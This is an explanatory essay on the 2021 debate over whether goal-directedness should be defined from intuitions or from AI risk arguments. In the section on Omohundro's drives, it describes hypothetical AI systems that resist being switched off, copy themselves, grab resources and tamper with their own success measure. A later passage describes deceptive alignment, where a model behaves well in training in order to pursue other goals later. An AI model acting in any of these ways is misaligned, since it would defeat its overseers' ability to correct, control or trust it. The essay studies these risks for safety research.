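# Adam Shimi's argument against defining goal-directedness from AI risk arguments

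## Goal-directedness and the search for a definition

A system is goal-directed if it aims at some goal. The term matters in AI safety research because many arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe (the "risk arguments") start from the premise that the AI will pursue goals that differ from ours. For a long time nobody had defined goal-directedness well, and researchers disagreed about how to look for a definition. In January 2021 Adam Shimi, an AI alignment researcher, argued that they should start from intuitions about what it means to have a goal, and only then test the definition against the risk arguments. Daniel Kokotajlo, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, who also work on AI risk, each wanted the risk arguments to play a larger part, and in August 2021 Shimi wrote that he had been wrong.

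This dispute about method matters because the definition determines which AI systems the risk arguments apply to. If it covers every machine, the arguments imply that even a thermostat might seize power, which nobody expects. If it excludes a dangerous design, the people who build that design will be wrongly reassured.

### Must advanced AI have goals?

The discussion began with four posts that Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, published between December 2018 and January 2019. The first, *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), presents what he called the misspecified goal argument. According to this argument, a very intelligent AI system will be able to make long-term plans to achieve its goals, and if those goals are even slightly wrong, the system "will become adversarial and work against us".

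A small error in an AI's goal can do great damage, partly because the best possible behavior for a nearly right goal can be terrible by the standard of the goal people had in mind. Another reason is convergent subgoals, which are aims such as self-preservation or gaining resources that help with almost any final goal. An AI whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off.

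Shah accepted this argument for an AI that has goals, but doubted whether an AI must have any. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), he recalled that much of the writing on AI risk assumed a superintelligent system would maximize something over the long-term future. Authors seldom stated this assumption, which made it hard to question, and it had led Shah to think of AI safety as the problem of giving the AI the right goal.

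If intelligence by itself guarantees goals, that is the only problem left to solve. But if AI will have goals only because people find such systems useful, engineers could look for designs that do the same work without the same danger. Shah's candidates included a system that follows instructions with enough common sense not to resist new ones, and a collection of AI services that each work on a short, bounded task. He still thought superintelligent AI would quite likely be goal-directed by default, because of economic efficiency, and he didn't claim to know how to build the alternatives.

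One commenter based the economic case on competition, arguing that some people will want artificial agents that pursue goals better than humans can, and that their rivals will need similar agents to keep up. Shah thought this was a good argument, but that it leaves more ways to avoid the outcome than a mathematical necessity would.

All of this assumes that we can tell which systems are goal-directed, and Shah could not say exactly how. His rough idea was that a goal-directed system searches over possible actions and picks the best by some measure of goodness. This definition excludes many humans who are goal-directed but have no goal stored in the brain that they consult when they choose. It also includes a program that searches for actions whose names begin with the letter A, even though the program doesn't seem to aim at anything.

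### Two players and a reversed rule

Shah's best-known example concerns two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One uses minimax, an algorithm that uses the rules to look ahead through the possible continuations and chooses the move with the best guaranteed result. The other uses a lookup table that lists a move for every position. If the table contains the minimax moves, the two programs play identically, yet the minimax player seems to be trying to win and the lookup table doesn't.

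If the rule is reversed so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the minimax player, given the new rule, still plays perfectly, but the lookup table keeps making the old moves and loses to almost anyone.

For Shah, attributing a goal to a system means predicting what it will do in situations it hasn't met before. The risk arguments rely on such predictions. For instance, the worry about the off switch concerns what an AI would do in a new situation, when someone tries to switch it off. This suggested defining a system as goal-directed if, for some goal, one can predict the system's behavior in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal.

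A commenter objected that the table's moves had to come from somewhere, so perhaps goal-directed behavior went into making the table. Shah agreed, but replied that the goal that picks out a behavior need not be inside the AI system or long-term.

He was more troubled by an ambiguity in the characterization itself. Predictions based on a goal may be accurate, in which case the goal gives us information about the system. Or we may know so little about the system that "it is pursuing a goal" is merely our best guess. If so, the misspecified goal argument is much weaker, because it applies a crude model to extreme scenarios, where we should be very unsure. A definition of goal-directedness would have to make clear which of these is meant.

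### Why maximizing a utility function is not enough

An obvious candidate for a precise definition was to call a system goal-directed if its behavior maximizes the expected value of some utility function. A utility function gives each outcome or history a number that says how much an agent prefers it. Coherence arguments made this definition attractive. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original drink and less money. An agent much smarter than us shouldn't have weaknesses like this that we could spot, so it should look to us like a maximizer of expected utility.

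In a post of 3 December 2018 Shah showed that the candidate excludes nothing. Take any agent whatever, and let its policy be the rule that fixes its action *a* after each history *h*. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

Over ten steps, the agent scores ten under U, while any policy that departs from the agent's even once scores at most nine. The agent therefore maximizes U whatever it does. A utility function over whole histories can achieve the same result by giving 1 to the history that happened and 0 to every other.

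Shah's construction shows that any behavior maximizes some utility function, namely one that ranks that behavior highest. A robot whose motors run on a random number generator is therefore a perfect utility maximizer, even though it only twitches and won't gather resources or protect its off switch. Since not every behavior is goal-directed, goal-directedness can't be defined as maximizing some utility function.

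Critics replied that these utility functions are unnatural, and that the construction no longer works if utility depends only on the state of the world at a given moment. Others pointed out that training that rewards good outcomes would weed out a system that valued running in circles. Shah answered that such replies add a premise about what people will build and how they will train it. He found premises of that kind plausible but said they don't follow from the mathematics. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) later argued against him that coherence does push AI toward goals. But that push doesn't guarantee that an AI will have goals, and Shah's narrow claim has held up well. Even Ronny Fernandez, who thought Shah had missed something important, called the argument "technically sound" in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed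 behavior* (2019).

### Deconfusion and the literature review

By then researchers had a name for this kind of work, "deconfusion". Nate Soares (2018) used the word in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* to describe the aim of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. He meant, roughly, getting to the point where one can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. At ten, Soares wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. At twenty he was no longer confused. He was no better at mathematics than the best mathematicians of 1700, who had been as confused as he was at ten, but he had learned the concepts that Georg Cantor and others had since worked out.

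Soares thought AI safety was still short of such concepts. The words he could not yet explain without risk of talking nonsense included "optimization" and "aiming", and "aiming" is very close to goal-directedness.

In *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness*, Adam Shimi (2020) applied Soares's term "deconfusion" to Shah's concept of goal-directedness. Shimi wrote that trying to accomplish a goal sounds simple until one asks what counts as a goal, or how having a goal differs from being good at reaching it. He argued that nearly every approach to alignment would benefit from answers to these questions. For example, people who oversee an AI during training would know what to check for. The post also announced a literature review, which Shimi published with Michele Campolo and Joe Collman on 18 January 2021.

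The review treats intuitions somewhat as a scientist treats data. A theory of goal-directedness should agree with them in the simple, obvious cases, and anyone who wants to overrule one needs good grounds elsewhere. Shimi, Campolo and Collman went through work in AI alignment, philosophy and psychology, and drew from it five tests for any proposed definition:

- *What goals are.* The set of all utility functions is too large to serve as the set of goals. A definition must narrow it, or build goals from something else, such as the system's own concepts.
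- *Explainability.* A definition should supply a way to explain systems by their goals. The more goal-directed the system, the better such an explanation should predict its behavior compared with a mechanical one.
- *Generalization.* A more goal-directed system should adapt better when its environment changes.
- *Far-sightedness.* The timescale of a system's goals should lengthen as goal-directedness increases.
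- *Competence.* A system needs only a minimal ability to reach its goal, but a more goal-directed one should move toward it more efficiently.

The three had drawn these tests from other people's writing and said that they didn't necessarily share the intuitions behind them. When a newsletter summary presented the five tests as properties that a goal-directed system should have, Shimi asked for a correction, explaining that the tests were meant to make anyone who proposed a definition discuss them.

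The tests also differ in where they come from. Generalization has wide support. Psychologists have for decades contrasted goal-directed behavior, which is flexible but takes more effort, with habit, which is rigid but takes less, much as Shah contrasted minimax with the lookup table. But hardly anyone outside AI alignment requires far-sightedness, and a creature that looks only a minute ahead can still have goals. The review traces this requirement to safety worries such as convergent subgoals, which arise only for a system that considers more than the immediate future. So at least one of the "intuitions" probably came from the risk arguments.

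The idea of explainability owes most to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. In the physical stance, one predicts from its physical makeup and the laws of nature. In the design stance, one skips those details and assumes it will do what it was designed to do, as people do with their computers every day. In the intentional stance, one treats it as having beliefs and desires. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes Dennett's method for this, which is to treat the object as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and its purpose, work out what it ought to want, and predict that it will act accordingly. This is about all a human can do against a strong chess computer, since nobody can follow its workings, but a player can look for the best move and expect the computer to play it.

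Dennett holds that the intentional stance is worth taking where it improves prediction, and that a system whose behavior it predicts well really does have beliefs and desires, whatever is going on inside. Read as a definition of goal-directedness, this does fairly well on the five tests. Its weakness is that it doesn't specify how accurate the predictions must be or how much effort they must save. People are poor judges of this. Users of ELIZA, an early chatbot that did little more than spot keywords and turn sentences around, quickly grew attached to it, although a very short mechanical explanation covered everything it did.

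The review singled out two proposals as the most promising, and both are attempts to make the comparison exact. Fernandez proposed calling a system goal-directed when maximizing a utility function is the best explanation of its behavior, not just a possible one. This answers Shah's construction, because a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the twitching robot did has to contain the full list of twitches, so it is no simpler than the list. Laurent Orseau and colleagues had already tried something similar in 2018. They took the paths that systems traced in toy environments and computed, in the words of *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), whether each system was more likely an "agent" or "just a device". They classified a system that moved in circles as a device and one that went straight to a particular zone as an agent. How to measure the simplicity of a utility function in general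 remained an open question.

The other proposal came from the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who gave a fully mathematical definition. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least *g* if there are a utility function U and a prior ζ (a set of starting beliefs about the world) such that every policy π′ with at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g.

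K is the length of the shortest program that describes a thing, and D measures how far the prior departs from a standard all-purpose one, ζ₀. Informally, any program that matches the policy at its own goal must be at least *g* bits longer than a program that states the goal and the beliefs. Shah's trick fails here as well. The policy always matches itself, so *g* can't exceed K(π) − K(U) − D. If U merely spells out the policy, K(U) is about as large as K(π), so *g* can't be much above zero. The review found that the definition closely fits the efficiency half of the competence test, but noted that it contains nothing about long-term consequences. It also found the definition too compressed to judge without more study.

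Kokotajlo commented under the review that he didn't agree with drawing criteria from what people seemed to be saying, and would rather look for a definition that makes the standard risk arguments work. Shimi had once planned to pursue that approach alongside his own, but had dropped it without writing down why. He explained his reasons in a post on 19 January 2021, the day after the review came out.

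## Shimi's argument for starting from intuitions

In his post, Shimi distinguished two ways to work out what goal-directedness is. Researchers taking the forward approach start from philosophical intuitions about goals, such as the sense that the minimax player is trying to win and the lookup table isn't, and try to turn them into a definition. Those taking the backward approach start from the risk arguments and work out what property a system must have for those arguments to apply, and whether any coherent property fits.

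Shimi took up goal-directedness through Shah's four posts, wanting to understand Shah's arguments and find out whether the alternatives to goal-directed AI were workable. At first he expected two approaches, starting from intuitions and working backward from the risk arguments, to converge. He hoped this would settle whether the ideas people associate with goals matter to the risk arguments. But he grew less excited about working backward, and he tried it on a well-known paper to explain why.

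### A trial on two drives

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design will show the same few tendencies unless something explicitly counteracts them. He called these "drives", and they are an early version of what later writers call convergent subgoals. His running example is a robot that plays chess. Its goal seems harmless, but he expected such a robot to resist anyone who tried to switch it off, to break into other machines and copy itself, and to take resources without regard for anyone's safety, even though nobody would have programmed it to do these things.

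The argument concerns only systems that have goals. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, defines an intelligent system as one that is "attempting to accomplish some goal by taking actions in the world". He didn't care what the goal was, or whether engineers had built the system from neural networks or theorem provers. Goal-directedness is the one thing all the systems have in common, so the paper is a natural place to try the backward approach.

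The first drive is self-improvement. In the paper's abstract, Omohundro wrote that systems with goals develop "drives to model their own operation and to improve themselves". He reasoned that changes to a system's own software or hardware affect everything it does afterward. A faster algorithm or a better way of learning helps for as long as the system runs, so a system that looks ahead has a strong reason to search for such changes.

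He thought it would be futile to forbid a system to change its own code. If engineers lock the system out of its code, the lock is just another obstacle to its goal. If they give it an aversion to altering its code, it can build a second system without that aversion to run the improved algorithms for it.

Shimi looked for the feature of goal-directedness that this argument uses. He found only that a goal-directed system will do things that clearly improve its ability to reach its goal. He suspected that this would be hard to separate from the intuitions about goals that he was trying to define.

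He turned next to rationality, which Omohundro, like economists, took to mean maximizing expected utility. Suppose the chess robot is also meant to play checkers. It needs a way to weigh one game against the other, which a utility function provides. Omohundro thought the robot would maximize this function because of the expected utility theorem, which generalizes the argument about the drinker who pays for a cycle of swaps.

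Market competitors and rival species put pressure only on weaknesses they have already found, but a system that can examine its own code can look for weaknesses and remove them before anyone exploits them. Omohundro therefore expected self-improving systems to come as close to perfect rationality as their computing resources allow.

Shimi found the same property here. Goal-directed systems try to become better at accomplishing their goals. He added that this held for every other drive in the paper and, as far as he knew, for every argument about AI risk that uses goal-directedness.

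### The argument step by step

Written out in full, with a fourth premise that Shimi left mostly implicit, the reasoning is:

1. To follow the backward approach, a researcher takes the risk arguments and isolates the property of goal-directed systems that they use.
2. Omohundro's arguments for self-improvement and for rationality both use the property of trying to get better at reaching one's goal.
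3. All other risk arguments that involve goal-directedness use this property too.
4. Trying to get better at reaching one's goal is part of the intuitive idea of having a goal, and is no clearer than that idea.
5. Therefore the backward approach leads to the same intuitive idea that the forward approach sets out to define.
6. Therefore researchers should work on the intuitions directly.

Shimi has a good case, because the phrase "trying to get better at reaching its goal" contains both of the words that were unclear to begin with, "trying" and "goal". A researcher who extracts it from Omohundro's paper still can't say whether a lookup table tries to win, or whether a robot that twitches has twitching as its goal. The paper is little help here, because Omohundro assumes a system with a goal and goes on to describe what it will do. Philosophers and psychologists have much more to offer, such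 as Dennett's account of when it is useful to treat a thing as having desires, or the experiments that separate goals from habits. If somebody has to explain "trying" sooner or later, it makes sense to begin with the work of people who have studied it.

Shimi objected that the backward approach, which looks for the property a risk argument needs, leads back to the intuition that needed defining. Similarly, a dictionary that defines "aim" as "goal" is correct, but it doesn't help a reader who understands neither word. Shimi wasn't saying that the approach assumes what it is supposed to prove. Someone who looks for the property hasn't assumed what it is, or even that it exists.

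### Do two drives stand for all of them?

Shimi examined two of Omohundro's drives, to improve oneself and to become more rational, and extended the result to every risk argument he knew. These two suit his conclusion unusually well because both are plainly ways of getting better at something. Omohundro's paper also covers drives to protect the utility function from modification, prevent corruption of the system's measure of its own success, protect the system itself, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Shimi didn't discuss these individually, and they fit his description less well.

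Omohundro expected the chess robot to guard its off switch for the same reason as the AI that fetches coffee, but that reason applies only if the robot's goal includes future games. A robot that aims only to win the current game has no reason to resist being switched off afterward, however hard it tries to win and however much it improves during the game. The argument for self-protection also requires the robot to represent its own survival as something that affects how many games it wins.

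The drive to protect the measure of success depends on what the goal is about. Omohundro supposed that the chess robot has a register that counts the games it has won. A robot whose goal is to maximize the number in the register can raise the number and stop playing chess, but a robot whose goal is to win actual games gains nothing by doing so. Both robots may be equally good at finding ways to reach their goals, so trying to get better can't explain the difference between them.

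He argued that more resources, such as space, time, energy and matter, help with almost all goals, and that a system has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. Both claims are about what the system's goals include and leave out. A system whose goal was to win at chess *and* leave other people's property alone would try just as hard to reach its goal as one that only aimed to win at chess.

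So Shimi was right that one idea runs through all the drives, but most of them also need other conditions, which differ from drive to drive. A researcher who followed the backward approach could have collected those conditions, and they would have been useful because they help to distinguish a system that threatens people from one that merely has a goal.

Even the two drives Shimi examined require more of a system than he inferred from them. Shah's minimax player tries to win at tic-tac-toe if any simple program does, but it never tries to get better at winning, because it only searches over moves and rewriting its own code isn't a move. Omohundro's argument for self-improvement applies to systems that can foresee what a change to themselves would do, and the minimax player can't. This casts doubt on the premise that the property Shimi found is just the intuitive idea of having a goal, since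 the minimax player intuitively has a goal but lacks the property.

The argument for rationality also has a gap. According to *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's paper, a key assumption is that AI systems will seek to re-express their goals as a utility function. The expected utility theorem doesn't directly imply this. It shows that an agent whose decisions don't fit any utility function will lose something in certain circumstances, not that the agent will be driven to rebuild itself. Rebuilding might take more resources than the agent was losing, and Omohundro himself accepted that real systems can only approximate full rationality because it requires too much computation. Concluding that a system that tries to do better will become a utility maximizer requires a further premise about the form its goals will take. Shimi's reading omits that premise, although the form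 of goals was the first thing his own literature review proposed to test a definition on.

### Where to begin, or what to accept

It is also unclear how strong Shimi's conclusion is. He may mean that researchers should study intuitions first, because the risk arguments draw on them, and can later discard any that turn out not to matter. Or he may mean that researchers should reject any definition that clashes with the intuitions, even one that makes the risk arguments work perfectly.

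Shimi's argument supports the advice to start from intuitions much better than it supports the standard that a definition must agree with them. If the risk arguments borrow an everyday idea, that is a reason to look at the idea early on, but not to reject a definition that departs from everyday usage and serves the arguments just as well. The trial on Omohundro's paper also suggests that some intuitions matter less than others. Shimi's finding there is close to the review's test of competence, and has no obvious connection with whether people find it natural to explain a system by its goals. The post made agreement with intuitions a test, which left room for the stricter reading, but Shimi settled for the milder one when commenters pressed him.

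### Definition first, risk arguments last

Shimi didn't want to leave the risk arguments out. Researchers want to know in the end whether those arguments hold, so he gave them a place at the end of an extended forward approach with three steps:

definition of goal-directedness → test against philosophical intuitions → test against AI risk arguments

Shimi didn't think this was especially new. His impression was that Shah had a similar model in mind and might put more weight on the last step than Shimi did at that stage of the research.

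For example, suppose a researcher adopts Dennett's intentional stance as the definition. A strong chess computer fits it, and most people would agree that the computer is trying to win, so the definition matches intuition in this case. The researcher then uses the definition in the argument about the off switch. A chess computer that considers only moves on the board won't resist being switched off, so the argument doesn't hold for every system the definition covers. The researcher must then either narrow the definition or accept that the argument applies to fewer systems than people thought.

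In his exchange with Kokotajlo under the literature review, Shimi had explained why he would not go straight to the risk arguments and look for a property that makes them work. Kokotajlo had suggested that if no such property exists, the arguments are wrong. Shimi agreed, but thought that proving there is none "looks extremely hard", and he had little hope of directly settling whether one exists.

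This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could reach the negative verdict directly, since they would have to rule out every property anyone might propose. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that they could reach the positive one, which requires only a single property that works. Shimi expected the positive verdict, predicting that the risk arguments work for some definition close to the common intuitions. He was mainly uncertain about which systems count as less goal-directed and whether they could compete with goal-directed ones.

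Shimi proposed instead to formalize the cluster of similar ideas that people seem to have in mind when they talk about goals, in a way that satisfies most of them, and then test the risk arguments using the resulting definition. If the arguments work, the problem is solved. If they fail, he would take that as strong evidence that they fail in general. He admitted that this was a bet, because it assumes that how well the arguments work with a definition from the cluster is representative of how well they would work with any definition.

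The bet matters only if the arguments fail, because one definition that makes them work is enough to show that they can. A mistake would also do the most harm in that case, since people might dismiss a warning that a different definition would have supported. Pollsters can generalize from a sample because they draw it at random, but the intuitions in the cluster are just those that occurred to people who wrote about goals, and much of that writing concerns humans, animals and simple programs. An advanced AI might be dangerous because of some property that none of these writers had reason to notice.

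The cluster is more likely to be representative because some of the intuitions came from people who already had AI risk in mind. Far-sightedness is the clearest example, and self-protection depends on it, as the chess robot example shows. But this means the cluster is representative partly because researchers had already done some of the working backward from AI risk that Shimi wanted to put off.

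Shimi also allowed that some other important concept, unrelated to goal-directedness, might connect the risk arguments. He focused on goal-directedness because so many of the arguments seemed to rely on it, and he thought this was the best available way to clarify or refute them. That is a reasonable way to choose a research project, but his concession is harder to reconcile with his claim that the risk arguments "depend completely" on intuitions about goals. If they did, no unrelated concept could replace those intuitions.

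## The case for starting from the risk arguments

Kokotajlo found most of Shimi's replies under the literature review satisfying, but he still thought someone should search directly for a definition on which the standard risk arguments make sense. Shimi objected that it would be extremely hard to prove that no such definition exists. Kokotajlo replied that the best evidence would come from trying to find one.

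If capable people try for years to make the risk arguments work and keep failing, that is strong evidence against the arguments. Failure under one definition that Shimi built from what other people seem to mean by "goal" would be weaker evidence, because nobody designed that definition to make the arguments work. Kokotajlo allowed that such a failure might be equally strong evidence of a different kind, but he didn't expect to be fully satisfied until someone, maybe himself, had tried hard to make the arguments work.

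Kokotajlo also asked why the review had left out what he called the obvious definition. Its model case is a system that explicitly represents a possible state of the world, compares a range of plans by how likely they seem to bring that state about, and then follows one. Any other system is goal-directed if it is "relevantly similar" to this one. Kokotajlo liked the vagueness of that phrase because people then have to ask why they want to know whether a system is goal-directed.

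Shimi thought this was close to Dennett's intentional stance, which takes a perfectly rational agent as the model case and counts a system as similar if treating it as such an agent predicts its behavior well. Kokotajlo agreed, but pointed out that Dennett had already chosen a kind of similarity that ignores what goes on inside the system. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* illustrates the difference with a computing machine that emulates another of a different design, matching its behavior but not its mechanism.

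Shimi argued in an earlier post that goal-directedness should depend only on behavior, because what we want to predict from it, such as whether a system is safe, depends only on behavior. But people deciding whether to trust an AI have seen only some of its behavior, and its internal structure may be their best guide to the rest.

Kokotajlo also worried, in a comment on Shimi's post, that testing definitions against intuitions might rule out some that work for the risk arguments. For example, a definition might make those arguments work but count a company as more goal-directed than anyone who works there. Kokotajlo would let that odd result influence which definitions researchers try first, but he wouldn't require a definition to agree with intuition.

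Shimi agreed. He didn't fully share all the intuitions in the review, and he was happy to drop some to get a definition that served the risk arguments. Still, he wanted to keep the intuitions in mind because he believed that together they pointed in the right direction.

### Shah's standard for choosing a definition

Shah discussed the literature review in the *Alignment Newsletter*, his regular digest of AI safety research. He thought that looking for definitions that meet the five tests could be a useful research strategy, but he would use whichever definition "makes the AI risk argument work best".

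In a comment on Shimi's post, Shah confirmed that he had a similar model of the research and put more weight on its last step, the test against the risk arguments. He suspected that Kokotajlo was also talking about what the research should produce, not how to organize it. That reading fits Kokotajlo's worry about the intuition test. It doesn't fit his wish for someone to try hard to make the arguments work, because that is a view about what work needs doing.

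Shah had particular doubts about explainability, the test of whether goals help us explain and predict what a system does. In a comment on a draft of the review, he said this was a reasonable account of what people mean by goals. But he wanted a definition he could use to learn about AI risk, and he said this one couldn't help much with that.

His earlier posts suggest why. An amateur playing chess against Magnus Carlsen can predict that Carlsen will win without being able to predict any of his moves. But "an agent seeking a goal" is one of the simplest models we have, and Shah expected engineers to predict much more about an AI system they had built from what else they knew about it. If goal-directedness depends on how much goals add to our other explanations, a system becomes less goal-directed as engineers learn how it works, even though it remains just as dangerous. Kosoy's definition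 avoids this problem because it compares the lengths of programs, which don't depend on what anyone knows. But a chess computer's behavior also has a short explanation in terms of winning, and a chess computer isn't dangerous.

Shimi and his coauthors replied that people have better-calibrated intuitions about systems they can explain by goals, so a risk scenario involving such a system deserves more credence. They added that systems that are harder to explain this way might also be dangerous. This reply addresses how much to trust a risk scenario, not how dangerous the system is, so it doesn't answer most of Shah's doubt. Intuitions people formed by dealing with humans and animals may also not be well calibrated for advanced AI.

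Shah's own standard is too easy to meet if one considers only half of the risk argument. Someone could define a goal-directed system as one that will seize power when it can. Goal-directed AI would then be dangerous by definition, but we would have no reason to expect anyone to build it.

Shah acknowledged this other half in a comment on Grace's post about coherence. He wrote that the step from being intelligent to having goals, even weakly, was the relatively weak one in the current arguments. For example, he thought it questionable whether GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, cared about anything. A definition that makes the whole argument work has to pick out a property that both leads to danger and is one people are likely to give to an AI, on purpose or by accident.

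### Ngo's cluster of traits

Ngo doubted that the forward and backward approaches were distinct, and asked which intuitions the forward approach relies on. Researchers who use only their intuitions about human goals will probably miss important ideas. But if they use intuitions about extreme cases, such as superintelligent AI, they are doing much the same thing as people who start from the risk arguments.

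Ngo agreed with Shimi that the backward approach fails if it aims to isolate one fundamental property. But he called this aim "bad philosophy", because complex concepts don't have such a property. Tables and democracy have no formal definition, and philosophers have spent centuries trying to formalize concepts like knowledge and morality. Ngo thought it was often better to treat a concept as a loose cluster of traits. Researchers can ask which traits are worth including and how they affect one another, and then break down each trait in the same way.

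He had already done some of this for agency, a word he uses interchangeably with goal-directedness. Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) lists six traits, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Self-awareness.* The system understands that it is part of the world and that its behavior affects the world.
- *Planning.* It considers a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones.
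- *Consequentialism.* It chooses among them by the value of their outcomes.
- *Scale.* Its choices are sensitive to effects that are far away or far in the future.
- *Coherence.* Its parts work together to carry out the plan it judges best.
- *Flexibility.* It adapts its plans when circumstances change.

Shah's minimax player plans and compares outcomes, but only within a game of tic-tac-toe, and it has no model of itself as part of a world. Ngo's view is that once we know this, there is no further fact about whether the program is *really* goal-directed.

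*AGI safety from first principles* also separates an agent's goals from the objectives that evolution or engineers selected it to do well at. Insects can contribute to complex societies by instinct, without understanding what they are doing. Ngo thought the same was probably true of AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, AI systems that play the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2. Dennett's stance leads to a different answer, because treating AlphaStar as if it wanted to win predicts its behavior well.

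Ngo noted that academic philosophers were moving toward his approach, which they call "conceptual engineering". It means designing a concept for a purpose instead of looking for its essence. Astronomers did something similar in 2006 when they adopted a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto. They already knew Pluto's size and orbit, and had to decide which bodies it was useful to group together.

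The purpose of Ngo's concept was to understand which AI systems are dangerous and how to avoid building them, so he counted his approach as a backward one. It has four steps:

1. People could build advanced AI systems that are dangerous in a way that intuitively involves something like agency.
2. These systems have certain kinds of thinking in common, such as making long-term plans and pursuing convergent subgoals. Dangerous humans share many of them.
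3. By asking what thinking makes such a system dangerous, researchers can identify traits that add a lot to the danger but little to the system's capabilities.
4. Engineers can then try to design training methods that prevent some of those traits from arising.

In his trial on Omohundro's paper, Shimi looked for a property that all the drives share. Ngo instead looks for several traits and asks what engineers would lose by leaving each one out. For example, an AI may be able to do an hour's work well without caring what happens next year. If engineers can train it not to care, they make it safer without having to settle whether it still counts as goal-directed.

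### Does a definition have to explain training?

The literature review had praised Ngo's six traits but objected that they describe how goal-directedness emerges, not what it entails, and so are less helpful than Dennett's stance for predicting what a system will do. Ngo replied that a definition can help us predict the future behavior of an existing system from its past behavior, or the behavior of systems we haven't yet observed from the way people train them. He gave three reasons to care more about systems we haven't observed:

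- Nobody had an artificial general intelligence to study, so to estimate how likely one was to be goal-directed, researchers had to consider how the trait might emerge.
- An AI might behave well during training only because this helps it to pursue other goals later. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, and it makes observed behavior a poor guide.
- If people do build a system with dangerous goals, they need to know where those goals came from in order to change the training.

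Shimi accepted the last reason outright. In answer to the others, he said he didn't mean to rely on observed behavior alone. He wanted a definition that people could check by examining the inside of a system, and could use to predict broadly what an AI with a given level of goal-directedness would do. Researchers could then study training to learn which levels were possible or likely. He thought this was the crux of their disagreement, since he would define goal-directedness first and study how it arises afterward.

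Ngo found both orders incomplete. In practice, he said, researchers start with a tentative definition, find examples and counterexamples, and adjust the definition to fit. He wanted the examples to be things people could build, not thought experiments such as Blockhead, a program that holds conversations by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table.

This advice also limits what we can learn from Shah's lookup table. A table for tic-tac-toe is easy to make, but a complete one for chess would be far too large to store. The intuition that a lookup table has no goals is therefore weak evidence about any system that engineers could train to do something difficult.

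Ngo was right that the two kinds of work have to go on together. Studying how a trait arises requires some way to recognize it, and a definition has to be tried on real systems before anyone can tell whether it is useful. He thought any remaining disagreement on this point wasn't particularly important.

### Shimi's reply and Halpern's method

In his reply to Ngo, Shimi wrote that he, too, usually thought of defining a property with its use in mind. But he believed there was probably a basic concept of goal-directedness, close to the human kind, that people can adapt for different purposes. Researchers could look for the version suited to AI alignment from the start, but he thought it was more efficient to find the basic concept first and then adapt it. In answer to Ngo's question about intuitions, he said that intuitions about humans supply the basic concept, and researchers account for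 the special features of advanced AI when they adapt it.

Shimi's model was Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell who has written books on knowledge and causation. Shimi quoted an interview in which the philosopher Jonathan Livengood says that Halpern goes through the puzzles philosophers have collected and shows how a formal definition deals with them. In one well-known puzzle, two children throw rocks at a bottle and the first rock shatters it. The first throw caused the bottle to break, even though the second rock would have broken it anyway, so a cause can't simply be defined as something the effect couldn't have happened without. Halpern then adjusts the core idea to suit the problem he wants to solve, even if the result looks unusual compared with ordinary language.

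Halpern's success is some evidence for Shimi's order of work. But it also supports Kokotajlo and Shah on how to judge the result, because Livengood argues that the problem determines which answers are right or wrong. He contrasts this with fitting a definition to intuitions for its own sake.

In the comments, Shimi conceded that his distinction between the forward and backward approaches had been getting shakier, and that Ngo's point "finally puts it out of its misery". But he thought researchers were still at the third of Ngo's steps, and that the way to complete it was to find a core concept and adapt it, so he kept his preferred starting point until August.

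The two men returned to the question of a core under Grace's post. Ngo compared expected utility to health points, the number that shows how close a video game character is to death. Someone could prove theorems about health points, but a doctor who set out to build an artificial liver "with the most HP possible" would learn nothing about cells or metabolism. Another commenter replied that a real health-point score would be a huge help in deciding which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed that it could be, but thought AI designers are more like the doctor building a liver, because they need to understand the concepts, instincts and desires that make up a goal.

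Shimi still expected utility functions to capture most of what matters, provided that researchers restrict them using assumptions about how the system thinks. Ngo pointed out that AI researchers had spent an era trying to map concepts inside a mind onto mathematical formalisms and had failed badly, though he didn't consider this decisive because the analogy was loose. Shimi replied that he expected the mapping to be easier when the aim is to understand behavior rather than make AI more capable.

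### One core or many traits?

By this point all four agreed that a definition should eventually help people understand AI risk. Where to begin was now mostly a question of efficiency, and the answer depended on whether goal-directedness has a core. If it does, studying familiar cases may be an efficient way to find it. If it doesn't, researchers who generalize from humans and simple machines may keep traits that have nothing to do with danger and miss others that do.

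Philosophers have had trouble finding such a core. Some have tried to define goal-directedness by what a system would do in other circumstances, much as Shah did. Tugby argues in *The property of goal-directedness* that this is hard to do without counterexamples, circularity or triviality. The AI safety debate had produced examples of each. The program that searches for actions beginning with A is a counterexample to Shah's first definition, "trying to get better at reaching its goal" is circular, and a utility function that rewards whatever a robot does is trivial.

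Ngo would take these failures as a sign that there is no single property to define. Tugby suggests instead that goal-directedness is a real property that we can't reduce to anything simpler. If so, Shimi was right that there is a core, but that may not help him much, because he wanted a formal definition that people could check against an actual system.

The thermostat is a good test of what a core would achieve. Dennett counts it as an intentional system. Definitions that require a system to search through possible actions exclude it, and the review found no way to reconcile the two views without rejecting half the literature. In a book on teleology, Tugby writes that thermostats are "arguably" goal-directed, and that even the water cycle might be. If informed people disagree this much about such a simple device, intuition can't settle whether a definition should include it.

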